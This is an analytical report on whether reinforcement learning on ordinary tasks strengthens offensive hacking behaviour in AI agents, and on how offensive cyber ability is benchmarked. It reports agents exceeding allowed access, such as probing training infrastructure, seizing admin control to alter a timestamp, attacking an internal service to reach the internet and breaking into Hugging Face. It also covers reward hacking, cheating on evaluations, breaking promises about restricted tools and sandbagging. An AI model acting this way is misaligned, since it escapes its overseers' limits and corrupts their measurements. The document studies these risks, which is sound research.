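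The order of training may matter too. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model from scratch and applied RL at various points during pretraining. This improved school mathematics results with both one attempt and 32 attempts. When they applied supervised fine-tuning first, RL still improved results with one attempt but worsened them with 32. They attribute this narrowing to fine-tuning, which is hard to reconcile with the mathematics results of Yue and colleagues, whose models narrowed even though they went straight from pretraining to RL. Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32 attempts, which may partly explain the difference.

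### Why many attempts measure coverage imperfectly

Part of this disagreement comes from how success is measured. No number of failures can show that a model's chance of success is zero. If a model fails 128 times out of 128, its true success rate could still be as high as 2.3% (at 95% confidence). Over thousands of training episodes, a rate far below that is enough to produce successes for RL to reinforce.

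The Gemma model in Qu's experiment scored zero in 9,600 attempts at 150 test problems, so anyone relying on that score would have predicted that RL would fail. Qu later looked at the training problems and found that the model had solved six of 2,000 at least once, with 64 attempts at each. That may be as little as one success in 21,000 attempts, but it was apparently enough to get learning started. The test problems also differed from the training problems, so the score was an imperfect measure of the model's coverage of the problems it trained on.

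A model can also appear to have an ability it lacks, because many attempts at a question with few possible answers will include some lucky guesses. Results also depend on the wording of the prompt, how much randomness the researchers allow in the output, and how many turns an agent gets. A base model often formats its answers badly because it has not been trained to follow instructions, and a test may count these answers as failures of ability.

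A score of zero is also not enough to tell what a model is missing. In Qu's experiment, models that had learned only one of the operations scored zero on the combined problems, and so did models that had learned both. The first group needed to learn another operation, while the second needed only practice at combining the two. Testing each operation separately helps but can still mislead, because some models used the second operation correctly in complete solutions yet failed nearly every time when asked to perform it alone.

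### What follows for security knowledge

A direct test would measure a model's security skills, train it by RL on tasks unrelated to security, and measure the skills again. No published experiment appears to have done this. The argument that RL on ordinary work brings out security knowledge therefore rests on results from mathematics, factual recall, search and programming.

Many developers include security tasks in RL, so their before-and-after figures do not show how training on other tasks affects security skills. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes RL in which an agent reproduces known software vulnerabilities, using a public source with tens of thousands of confirmed cases. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) reports gains of 5.8 and 9.7 points on two security benchmarks after RL, but the training combined security tasks with mathematics and instruction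 following, so there is no way to tell how much the mathematics contributed.

Direct training on security tasks works, at least on a small scale. In *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges* (2025), an 8-billion-parameter Llama model practised on cryptography puzzles from capture-the-flag competitions, and its average reward rose from about 0.6 to 0.9. But some of the gain may have had little to do with cryptography, since at first the model often wrote working code and then invented an answer before running it.

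Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) come closest to a test with unrelated tasks in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*. They trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with a trillion parameters, by RL on 1,700 tasks. The agent changed an existing code project in 1,000 of these and produced something specific at the command line in the other 700. The model improved on all six outside benchmarks they tried. Its score rose from 67.4% to 82.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, whose 89 tasks include software engineering, data science, system administration and security.

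That is a gain of 13 tasks, but Mehta and colleagues do not report how many of them involved security. They also took the starting score from another organisation's test of the same model. Because they ran each benchmark only once, their results cannot show whether the base model would have solved the same tasks with more attempts.

Mehta and colleagues' reading of the agent's work favours the view that RL brings out existing skills. On a benchmark of new software features, the base model's typical failed run had already passed 86% of the tests for the requested behaviour. After RL, the model kept better track of requirements and checked its work more carefully. They conclude that what carried over to new benchmarks was "a way of finishing work", and that the base model already had most of the knowledge it needed. If the same is true of security, an agent could become better at intrusion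 by becoming more thorough in general.

Other experiments found little or no transfer to different subjects. The search training by Zhai and colleagues had no effect on mathematics scores, with the trained and base models each solving 84 of 100 problems. Bansal and colleagues trained on mathematics, and results on six benchmarks in other subjects were essentially unchanged. Where skills did carry over, the new tasks resembled the training tasks. The biomedical agent in *KARL* improved at other kinds of search, and the models trained by Yang and colleagues improved on other sets of factual questions.

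Reward hacking learned on one task can also carry over to others. *Countdown-Code* (2026) used fine-tuning and RL to train a coding model on a number puzzle that it could cheat at. The model's rate of reward hacking on a separate programming benchmark rose from 4% to 41%. The training changed what the model tends to do, which required no new skill.

These results suggest that the answer differs for short and long offensive acts. Probing a network or opening an outside connection takes a few commands, and administrators have described both in public many times. A base model that correctly answers 88% of multiple-choice questions on offensive skills very likely gives such acts some small probability whenever it has a command line, so RL would not need to teach them. In a training run like Mehta and colleagues', with 1,700 tasks and eight attempts at each, an act with a probability of one in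 10,000 per episode would have a 74% chance of appearing at least once. Whether it then became more common would depend on the rewards.

A complete intrusion is more like the 50-step task, because it requires many actions in the right order and recovery from the ones that fail. A base model might be capable of every step and still never finish. In the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, RL most improved recovery from errors and persistence through long tasks, and ordinary coding work provides plenty of practice at both. Unrelated RL therefore plausibly increases both what an agent can do offensively and how readily it does it. But this is an extrapolation, and search training failed to improve mathematics, so the gains from coding may not carry over to intrusions.

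Comparing ROME with its pre-RL version would take many runs. The developers would have to run the earlier model for about 30,000 episodes without it opening a tunnel to rule out, with 95% confidence, a rate of one in 10,000 episodes or higher.

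## Why a reward for ordinary work can favour offensive actions

A reward for fixing bugs or filling in spreadsheets would seem to have no bearing on whether an agent probes a network. The argument that it can has five steps:

1. Before RL, the model gives some offensive actions a probability above zero.
2. Over a long training run, the agent sometimes tries one.
3. The reward depends on the result, and not on how the agent got it.
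4. On some tasks, an unauthorized route scores better than anything else the agent can manage.
5. Training therefore makes that route more common.

The argument applies even if no developer deliberately rewards hacking and the model has no goal beyond its task. There is little dispute about the starting probability, at least for short actions, but the rest of the argument needs more support.

### How a rare action spreads

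An action has to occur before RL can make it more likely. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) illustrates this with a small simulation. If none of the available actions had a trait, training could not make that trait more common, even if the trait would have been correlated with high rewards.

Once an action does occur, its growth depends on how common it already is. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), a paper on how RL narrows a model's range of strategies, derives an equation for this. In simplified form it is:

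Δπ = η × π × f + noise

Here π is the current probability of a course of action, Δπ is the change in that probability in one training step, η is the learning rate, and f measures how strongly the rewards favour that course of action. Because π appears on the right-hand side, the probability of a rare course of action grows slowly even when the rewards strongly favour it. If each step raised the odds of a course of action by 1%, one that started at one in 10,000 attempts would take about 460 steps to reach 1% of attempts, but only about 460 more to reach half. A developer who looked for it early in the run could easily miss it.

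Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* calls the same pattern "rich-get-richer" dynamics. If the pattern holds in large runs, RL mostly enlarges existing differences, so the habits a model brings from pretraining and fine-tuning matter a great deal.

Modern training runs are large enough that rare actions are likely to occur. The Reflection Team (2026) collected several million tasks for the model in *Beam Model Technical Report* and kept nearly one million for the final RL run, compared with the 1,700 that Mehta and colleagues used.

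### What the reward leaves out

ROME earned its reward when every test passed, and the tests did not check how it made them pass. In a theoretical paper, *The Off-Support Barrier*, Watanabe (2026) argues that scoring only the outcome rewards every path to it, and so strengthens a general habit of finding any path that passes the check.

Some rewards are more complex. On Beam's software and command-line tasks, a second model served as a judge, looking for reward hacking in attempts that had passed the tests. If it found any, the attempt earned no more than a failed attempt of the same length. The developers revised the judge's instructions during the run as the agent discovered new hacks.

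However, the judge was given only the agent's final changes to the code. It could catch a program with hard-coded answers, but it could not have detected that the agent had probed a network on the way to a legitimate-looking solution. The developers also monitored the agent's written reasoning for signs of hacking, but did not penalize the agent for what they found.

Beam's reward also included a small penalty for length, so an agent that explored its environment needlessly would score slightly worse than one that went straight to the answer. Probing would therefore raise the score only if it helped in some way that outweighed the penalty.

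### A worked example

Whether an unauthorized route spreads depends heavily on how well the agent does without it. The formula from the previous section for RL with a drift penalty, which Watanabe also uses, makes this easy to calculate:

q(y) ∝ p(y) × exp(R(y) / β)

In an illustrative example, an agent starts with a probability p of 0.0001 of taking an unauthorized route. Success earns a reward R of 1, failure earns 0, and the penalty strength β is 0.1. These numbers do not describe any real agent.

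The formula multiplies the weight of every successful route by exp(10), or about 22,026. On a blocked task, only the unauthorized route succeeds, so its weight becomes 0.0001 × 22,026, or about 2.2. The failing routes keep a combined weight of about 1. After training, the unauthorized route therefore accounts for 2.2 / 3.2, or about 69%, of attempts.

If an honest route already succeeds half the time, its weight becomes 0.5 × 22,026, or about 11,013, and the unauthorized route's weight of 2.2 is about 0.02% of the total. The table adds two cases in between.

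| Honest success before training | Honest success after training | Unauthorized route after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (blocked task) | 0% | 69% |
| 0.01% | 41% | 41% |
| 1% | 98.6% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 99.98% | 0.02% |

When two routes earn the same reward, training leaves their ratio unchanged. If the honest route starts out 5,000 times as common as the unauthorized one, it stays that way, and both grow only by replacing attempts that used to fail. The unauthorized route gains on the honest one only if it scores better. For example, if the honest solution earned 0.8 because it missed a minor check, the unauthorized route in the bottom row would reach about 0.15%, which is still rare but 15 times its starting rate.

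The result for blocked tasks depends heavily on the reward and the penalty. If β were 0.2, the agent would take the unauthorized route only 1.5% of the time, and if β were 0.05, it would do so more than 99.9% of the time. With β unchanged, a judge that caught the route half the time and cancelled its reward would also reduce its use to 1.5%, because the average reward would fall to 0.5. This assumes the agent does not find a variant that the judge misses.

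The formula makes other assumptions that real training does not meet:

- Training continues until it reaches the ideal result. Real runs stop earlier, and an agent that never tries the route will never learn it.
- The tasks, the rewards and the penalty stay fixed. Developers often change them during a run, and some use no drift penalty at all.
- The model can adjust its behaviour on each task separately. In reality the same parameters handle every task, so a habit learned on blocked tasks can spread to ordinary ones. Restraint learned on ordinary tasks can spread too.

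### Blocked tasks in training

Common training methods give rare successes extra weight. In GRPO, for example, the model makes a group of attempts at each task, and each attempt's "advantage" determines how strongly training reinforces it. In the version that Soubki and colleagues used in their simulation, the advantage is the attempt's reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four of eight attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of 1. If only one succeeds, its advantage is about 2.6.

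If only one of eight attempts at a blocked task succeeds, it must have used an unintended route, and this method reinforces it more than twice as strongly as a typical solution to a task of medium difficulty. If all eight fail, each has an advantage of zero, and the agent learns nothing from the task. It therefore does not learn to stop and report that the task is impossible, unless the developers reward that separately.

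Developers try to remove blocked tasks. The Reflection Team checked that each software task failed before the reference solution and passed after it, and removed tasks on which they saw the agent cheat. Like ROME's developers, they also removed tasks that were so hard that all or nearly all attempts failed. But a difficulty filter can fail to remove a blocked task if the agent has learned to complete it by an unauthorized route. If the agent succeeds this way a third of the time, the task looks ideal for training when judged by success rate alone.

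A task can also pass every check and become blocked later, when a service it depends on stops responding. OpenAI describes this as a persistent problem in its training. The company tries to repair faulty tasks, but at the scale of its runs, unstable infrastructure and small configuration errors make it hard to ensure that an agent can solve every task as intended.

### What OpenAI found in its training runs

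The *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* contains the best evidence that rewards have strengthened this kind of behaviour. OpenAI published it in August 2026, after agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. To find out where the behaviour came from, OpenAI reviewed agents' written reasoning and outputs from earlier training and evaluation runs. In one training run that contributed to the main model involved, agents probed infrastructure outside their task more and more often as training went on, especially when tools or internet access they expected were missing or broken.

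In one of the report's two examples of rewarded behaviour, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, although it could send inputs to the hidden library and compare the outputs. The agent exploited a flaw in the setup to reach the original and copied it. It earned a reward for this, which reinforced the behaviour.

In the other example, an agent had to publish a post with a particular update time on a practice social media site. The site's interface had no way to set the time. The agent explored its environment widely and found a program running with administrator rights. It used the program to take control of the machine and change the time, which also earned a reward.

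The social media task was blocked, but the agent could in principle have completed the library task by testing the library to work out its behaviour, though copying was much easier. An agent can therefore earn a reward by an unauthorized route even on a task that has an honest solution, if it would otherwise usually fail.

An agent can also respond to a blocked task by attempting an attack that fails. On May 8, 2026, an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that required documents stored online, but it had no internet access. OpenAI had not intended the task to be impossible. After reasoning about the problem at length, the agent tried to get online by attacking an internal service that supplied software packages. It failed, but other agents reached the internet through the same service later that month.

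The spreadsheet case is a good candidate for surfacing, because nobody asked for an attack and the task was unrelated to security. But the intended way to do the task was unavailable, as in o1's security challenge. The run may also have included security tasks, in which case rewards for ordinary work were not the only influence.

The agents presumably also became more capable and more persistent during the run, and either change could have increased probing without any reward for it. OpenAI examined this run because of what the resulting model later did, so the rise in probing may not be typical. Repeating the run with the blocked tasks repaired, or with no reward for episodes that included probing, would show how much the rewards contributed.

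Even in these runs, most cheating needed little security knowledge. OpenAI found that agents usually looked for answers on public websites or in a project's history. The company also notes that developers often want agents to find shortcuts, which makes it difficult to separate acceptable shortcuts from cheating during training.

Evaluations support the idea that agents turn to unintended methods when honest work fails. In the evaluation that led to the intrusion, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents discussed tasks on a message board they had improvised without permission, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed, though only 22% of the total. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved. Some of the unsolved tasks may be very hard rather than impossible, and agents given more time also used the board more, so impossibility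 may not explain the whole difference.

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 models on multi-step tasks that offered shortcuts, such as reading files meant for the grader. Models that almost never took the shortcuts on standard tasks took them more often on harder versions. Thaman also compared two DeepSeek models with the same pretraining. The one trained mainly by RL took shortcuts 13.9% of the time, compared with 0.6% for the one trained mainly on demonstrations. Their later training also differed in other ways, so RL may not explain the entire gap.

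### Behaviour that spreads without a reward of its own

An action can also become more common because it tends to occur in successful episodes, even if it contributes nothing to them. Soubki and colleagues call this trait hitchhiking, by analogy with evolution, where a feature can spread because it goes along with others that help an animal survive. For a trait that is visible in the agent's output, they derive:

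ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

T is the average level of the trait, s is how much of it a particular output shows, and ω is the output's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when training tends to raise the probability of outputs that show more of the trait.

Suppose that 1% of episodes include a network probe. These episodes succeed 60% of the time, compared with 40% for the others, only because persistent agents explore more and solve more tasks. If a training step makes every successful episode 10% more likely, the share with a probe rises from 1% to about 1.03%, and such small increases can add up over the many steps in a run.

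Soubki and colleagues tested the equation by training a small Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question included a suggested answer that was sometimes wrong, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the suggestions were right 75% or 90% of the time, two of three models at each level followed almost every wrong suggestion in a later test. When the suggestions were right 25% of the time or less, none did.

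The equation closely matched the measured changes. But following a suggestion helped the model whenever the suggestion was right, so this was more like a shortcut than a useless habit. The simulation is a purer case because the trait had no effect on the reward and still spread when it was more common among good actions. The equation accounts for a change between two existing versions of a model and does not predict how training will go.

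RL may strengthen reward-seeking, which is more general than any particular action. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. A grader is whatever process scores the model's output.

Reward hacking and reward-seeking can each occur without the other, and Meinke (2026) gives an example of each case in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*. A game-playing program hacked its reward by steering a boat in circles to collect points, but it had no concept of a grader. A model that decides against cheating on a test because a grader would probably notice is reward-seeking, although it behaves as its developers intended.

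To measure reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of the same model on invented documents. In one copy's documents, graders reward finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other copy's documents, these preferences are reversed. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by using a restricted tool they had promised a supervisor not to use.

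They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of an RL run without safety training. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time after reading that graders reward completion, and 9% of the time after reading that they reward honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Before reading any of the documents, the late version broke its promise at a rate close to 87%, so it was already behaving much as if only completion counted.

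The test resembles a blocked task because the agent can finish only by doing something it is not allowed to do. A model like the late version might therefore become more willing to use an unauthorized route even if RL never rewarded one. However, using the restricted tool required no security skill, so the experiment is evidence only about willingness.

Training gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to hack its rewards made it more reward-seeking on a similar test, in which the documents described preferences about coding style. Its average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. A model based on Kimi K2.5 changed far less after similar training, according to *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same research.

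The effect of RL may not be universal either. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the o3 result on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RL, but did not find it. A difference in the amount or variety of RL could explain this, but a single failed replication on a different model cannot establish that.

In theory, varied training favours general strategies over tricks that work on only one kind of task. If a run of 1,000 training steps covers 100 kinds of task equally, a trick that works on only one kind is reinforced in about 10 steps, while a strategy that works on every kind can be reinforced in all 1,000. In the mathematical toy model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it starts out very unlikely, provided the training is varied enough. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026),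 written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, likewise predicts that more varied training with the same computing power favours strategies that work across environments.

Looking for another way in when the expected one fails is also a general strategy, which can help with a missing file, a broken tool or a badly designed website. If the prediction is right, adding more kinds of ordinary work could strengthen this strategy. However, these models concern reward-seeking, and nobody appears to have tested them on network probing.

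### Three explanations for why agents try it

Selection by reward explains how an action spreads, but not why an agent tried it in the first place. There are at least three possibilities:

- **Instrumental reasoning.** The agent works out that more access would help it finish the task. Watanabe favours this account of the Hugging Face intrusion, arguing that network access and administrator rights were useful for the task and carried no penalty.
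- **Imitation.** The agent continues a familiar pattern. Administrators who run into a failed download often test the connection, look for other machines and switch to an account with more rights, and a model has read many records of them doing so.
- **Undirected exploration.** The agent tries many available actions with no particular plan, and some of them happen to be offensive.

An agent's behaviour on a single task may fit all three explanations, so telling them apart requires changing the task. The table gives the results expected under each one.

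| Explanation | If extra access clearly cannot help | If the system is unlike any in public writing |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental reasoning | The agent rarely seeks access | The agent works out a new way to get it |
| Imitation | The agent seeks access anyway when the situation looks familiar | The agent seeks access much less often |
| Undirected exploration | The agent tries it about as often as other actions | The agent still tries whatever is available |

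Researchers could also make the model's output less random. The behaviour should then become rarer if it comes from undirected exploration, but mostly persist if it comes from a deliberate plan or a strongly learned pattern.

No published experiment appears to have made these comparisons for offensive actions. OpenAI's spreadsheet case looks like instrumental reasoning, since the agent thought at length about the obstacle and then tried to reach the documents it needed. In the social media case, the agent seems to have explored broadly at first and acted with a purpose once it found something useful. Imitation could have influenced both cases by making some options more likely to come up.

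An agent's written reasoning is useful but inconclusive evidence of why it acted. Thaman found that agents gave an explicit rationale in 72% of reward hacking episodes, often presenting the shortcut as a sensible way to finish the job. Højmark and colleagues caution that a model's stated reasoning often does not closely match what it finally does. A model could continue a pattern from an administrator's log while writing a plausible reason for it.

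The explanations can also apply at different stages of the same training run. An agent might first gain access by chance, earn a reward, and later seek access deliberately. The reward is the same in each case, so the selection argument holds whichever explanation is right. But the explanation matters for prevention. Repairing blocked tasks would remove most of the reason to seek access as a way of completing them, but a model that imitates administrators might still probe a network whenever it saw a familiar error.

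ROME's cryptocurrency mining is hard to explain with this argument, because no known task rewarded it and mining does not help a program pass its tests. The statement on X claimed that the task was a security audit. If so, creating a suspicious process might have had some connection with the reward, but that account is unconfirmed.

Trait hitchhiking is another possibility, but on average it would have made mining more common only if episodes with mining succeeded more often than others. If there were very few such episodes, mining could also have become more common because several of them happened to succeed by chance.

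Alternatively, RL may never have strengthened the mining, and a rare tendency may have appeared just because training included so many episodes. The developers could distinguish these possibilities by publishing how often mining occurred at each stage of training and how often episodes with mining earned a reward.

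## How offensive ability is measured

Researchers use separate tests to measure whether a model can recall facts about computer security, solve practice exercises, attack real software, and navigate a large network. A good result on one test is only weak evidence about the others. For example, a model may recall a fact but fail an exercise that depends on it, or solve exercises but fail against real software or in a large network.

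### Recall of facts

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a widely used test of recall, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). The test has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. According to *Exploration Hacking* (2026), it was created partly because existing tests of dangerous abilities were private and narrow. WMDP is a proxy because it measures knowledge that would presumably make a model more useful to an attacker, without requiring the model to attack anything.

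Each question has four options. If a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest at random, its average score will be:

score = k + (1 − k) / 4

If a model guesses at random among four options whenever it doesn't know the answer, a score of 55% corresponds to knowing 40% of the answers. The true share is probably lower, because a model that can rule out an option or two will guess right more than a quarter of the time.

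Multiple-choice questions no longer separate strong models well. Even the small Qwen3-8B-Base scored 88% on Suryanto and colleagues' questions about offensive skills, which leaves stronger models little room to score higher. Researchers now use WMDP mainly to study how to remove knowledge from models. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) still measures removal by how far accuracy falls on WMDP's biology and security questions.

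### Contained exercises

In a capture-the-flag task, the agent faces a target system with a weakness and must retrieve a hidden string of characters, called a flag. Scoring is simple because the agent either submits the right string or doesn't, and it has practically no chance of guessing the flag.

*Cybench* (2024) has 40 such tasks. With so few, a score of 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way. Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) point out in *ExploitGym* that capture-the-flag benchmarks use artificial flaws in fairly small programs, and that frontier models already do well on many existing security benchmarks.

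The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has its own capture-the-flag tasks, graded from beginner to expert. Before April 2025, no model could complete the expert tasks. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time, as the institute reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

The institute also uses contained exercises to estimate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, it estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In February 2026, it estimated that the best models' horizon was doubling every 4.7 months, down from an estimate of 8 months in November 2025.

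Only six of the exercises take an expert eight hours or more. By May, Mythos Preview could solve all six on every attempt and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could solve five of them on every attempt, so the institute could no longer estimate how long a task would have to be before these models became unreliable.

### Flaws in real software

ExploitGym, which OpenAI was running when its agents broke into Hugging Face, consists of 898 tasks built on real flaws. Each task gives the agent a program's source code, a description of a known flaw and an input that triggers it. The agent must turn these into a working attack that runs unauthorized code. The flaws are in ordinary programs (520 tasks), the engine that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser (185), and the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system (193).

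The flag sits where only a successful attack can reach it. Capturing it doesn't show that the agent used the flaw named in the task, because the agent might have used an easier one. A second model therefore reads the record of the attempt and judges whether the agent used the named flaw. Wang and colleagues checked two of these judges on 58 attempts they had labelled by hand. One judge matched their labels on all 58, and the other on 56.

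Each agent had two hours and one attempt per task, with the developers' safety filters off. The researchers first ran the tasks with standard defences that make such flaws harder to exploit turned off, then turned them on and repeated the tasks the agent had solved.

| Model | Flags captured | Solved using the intended flaw | Still solved with defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
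| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 0 |

GPT-5.5 captured 90 flags, and Mythos Preview 69, without relying on the intended flaw. Usually the agent had noticed a more useful flaw nearby. Occasionally it decided that the intended flaw would not work and searched for others. Leaving these attempts out of the main score makes sense for comparing models on the same problem. The total number of flags is more informative about whether offensive ability will surface during other tasks, because an agent looking for a way around an obstacle can use any flaw it finds.

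Scores have risen considerably since May. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 42.4% for that OpenAI model on ExploitGym, compared with 17.5% for Mythos Preview in the original tests. The two tests may have used different time limits or instructions, so the gap between the models may be smaller than the gap between their scores.

A harder kind of test gives the agent a real system and no known flaw to start from. Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models, runs such tests on software and hardware. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, it reported that the model solved 63% of the challenges it rates Easy, 30% of the Medium ones and 39% of the Hard ones, but none of those it rates Elite. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 14% of the Easy challenges, 15% of the Medium ones and 17% of the Hard ones. Both models solved a larger share of the Hard challenges than of the Medium ones, so the ratings are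 a poor guide to what is difficult for a model.

### Intrusions through a whole network

A complete intrusion involves many machines and many steps that depend on each other. To test whether agents can carry one out, the AI Security Institute uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of computers and services that contain weaknesses. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from reconnaissance to full control, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The institute counts how many steps an agent completes and in how many attempts it completes all 32.

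Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in April 2026. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best. The table shows how results changed over the rest of the year.

| Reported | Range | Model | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
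| May 2026 | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

With only ten attempts, the rise from three to six on The Last Ones could easily be luck. The result on Cooling Tower is better evidence that the newer version had improved, because the older one could not complete that range. The December results are less likely to be luck, because a model that succeeds in 12 of 12 independent attempts has a true success rate of at least 78%, with 95% confidence.

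Zero Energy is also a much harder range than The Last Ones, which is weakly defended and has a deliberate route for the attacker to find. Zero Energy has stronger security controls and no planned way in, as the institute explained in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The institute built it over five months with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). As a rough comparison, The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 Sol nearly completed The Last Ones, but it never solved Zero Energy.

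GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours, at an estimated cost of $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Many headlines reported a time of about five hours, which was GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run. Both models built their own tools and tested their own hypotheses about the network, behavior the institute had not seen in its ranges before.

The Decoder also reported that the open model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5 on The Last Ones, and that open models were about seven months behind the best closed ones on that test. The gap matters because anyone can download an open model and train it further.

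The conditions of the Zero Energy test affect what the result means. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) sets them out in detail:

- The models ran without the cyber safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use.
- The network had automated security controls, but no people were watching for intruders or responding to them. The test therefore provides no evidence about whether a model could avoid detection.
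- A mistake in the setup gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than the institute intended. They had no login credentials, but their position was like that of an attacker who already has a foothold.
- The models had no internet access.
- The network was smaller than most companies' networks and had no cloud systems or real users. This meant fewer ways in but also less to find a way through.

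Because of the setup error, the result is better evidence about moving through a network than about breaking into one from outside. The institute plans to test the two skills separately in the next version.

OpenAI rates a model's cyber ability as "Critical", its highest level, if the model can do either of two things. The first is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. The second is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. The institute believes its results support a "Critical" rating for both Astra models. Those results come from one simulated target and mostly concern the second ability.

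### Scores that are too low

A failed test can mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers did not elicit it. In an extreme example from ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 solved 120 tasks with safety filters off. When Wang and colleagues turned on OpenAI's default filters and used their ordinary prompt, the same model solved none, and in 88% of cases the filters stopped it before it had used any tools. Because filters can hide a model's ability, the AI Security Institute has developers' filters switched off when it wants to know what a model can do.

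A model can still score below its ability when its filter is switched off. GPT-5.4 refused 36 ExploitGym tasks on safety grounds, and GLM-5.1 refused 23, because they were trained to decline such requests. Claude Opus 4.7 solved fewer tasks than the older Opus 4.6, and often stopped early after concluding that a flaw was not exploitable. It averaged 14 minutes per task, compared with 67 for Opus 4.6, so its lower score may be due more to giving up early than to a lack of skill.

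Time and computing budgets have a similar effect, though not on every model. When Wang and colleagues allowed six hours per task, Opus 4.6 gained almost nothing after the first half hour, which suggests that it had reached the limit of its ability. Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well after two hours. To measure time horizons, the AI Security Institute limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare old and new ones. Without that cap, recent models succeed so often that the institute cannot calculate a horizon.

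GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on Zero Energy may not mean that it lacks the ability, for the same reason. The institute notes that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or a different prompt. A model might also perform badly on purpose, which is known as sandbagging. The institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* compares ten ways of detecting this.

Unsolvable tasks can lower an agent's score. Not every flaw in ExploitGym has a proven solution, and some may be impossible to exploit. If so, even a perfect agent would score below 100%, and nobody knows how far below.

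### Scores that are too high

An agent can capture a flag without having the skill the task is supposed to test. The AI Security Institute examined this in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which defines cheating as reaching the goal by a shortcut that is out of scope or against the rules. Even hacking exercises limit what the agent may attack.

Britain's AI safety institute had another model check records of its cyber evaluations for violations. All five models tested had tried to cheat. Agents searched the internet for solutions, attacked machines other than the target, or probed the scoring software for the answer. The rate of cheating attempts for GPT-5.4 was 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The measured rates are probably too low, since the monitoring model can miss cases.

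A model's own account and its written reasoning don't reliably reveal cheating, so the institute also reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes a score. To its knowledge, no successful cheating has inflated its published results, but it notes that cheating significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI abilities.

A model that cheats is not always less capable than its score suggests. Finding a solution online takes no offensive skill, but breaking into the machine that runs the test takes considerable skill, even though it is not the intended problem. *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) recounts an extreme case, in which agents in OpenAI's ExploitGym evaluation took solutions from Hugging Face's production database. Their scores on the affected tasks did not measure the intended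 skill, but the break-in required more skill than many of the tasks.

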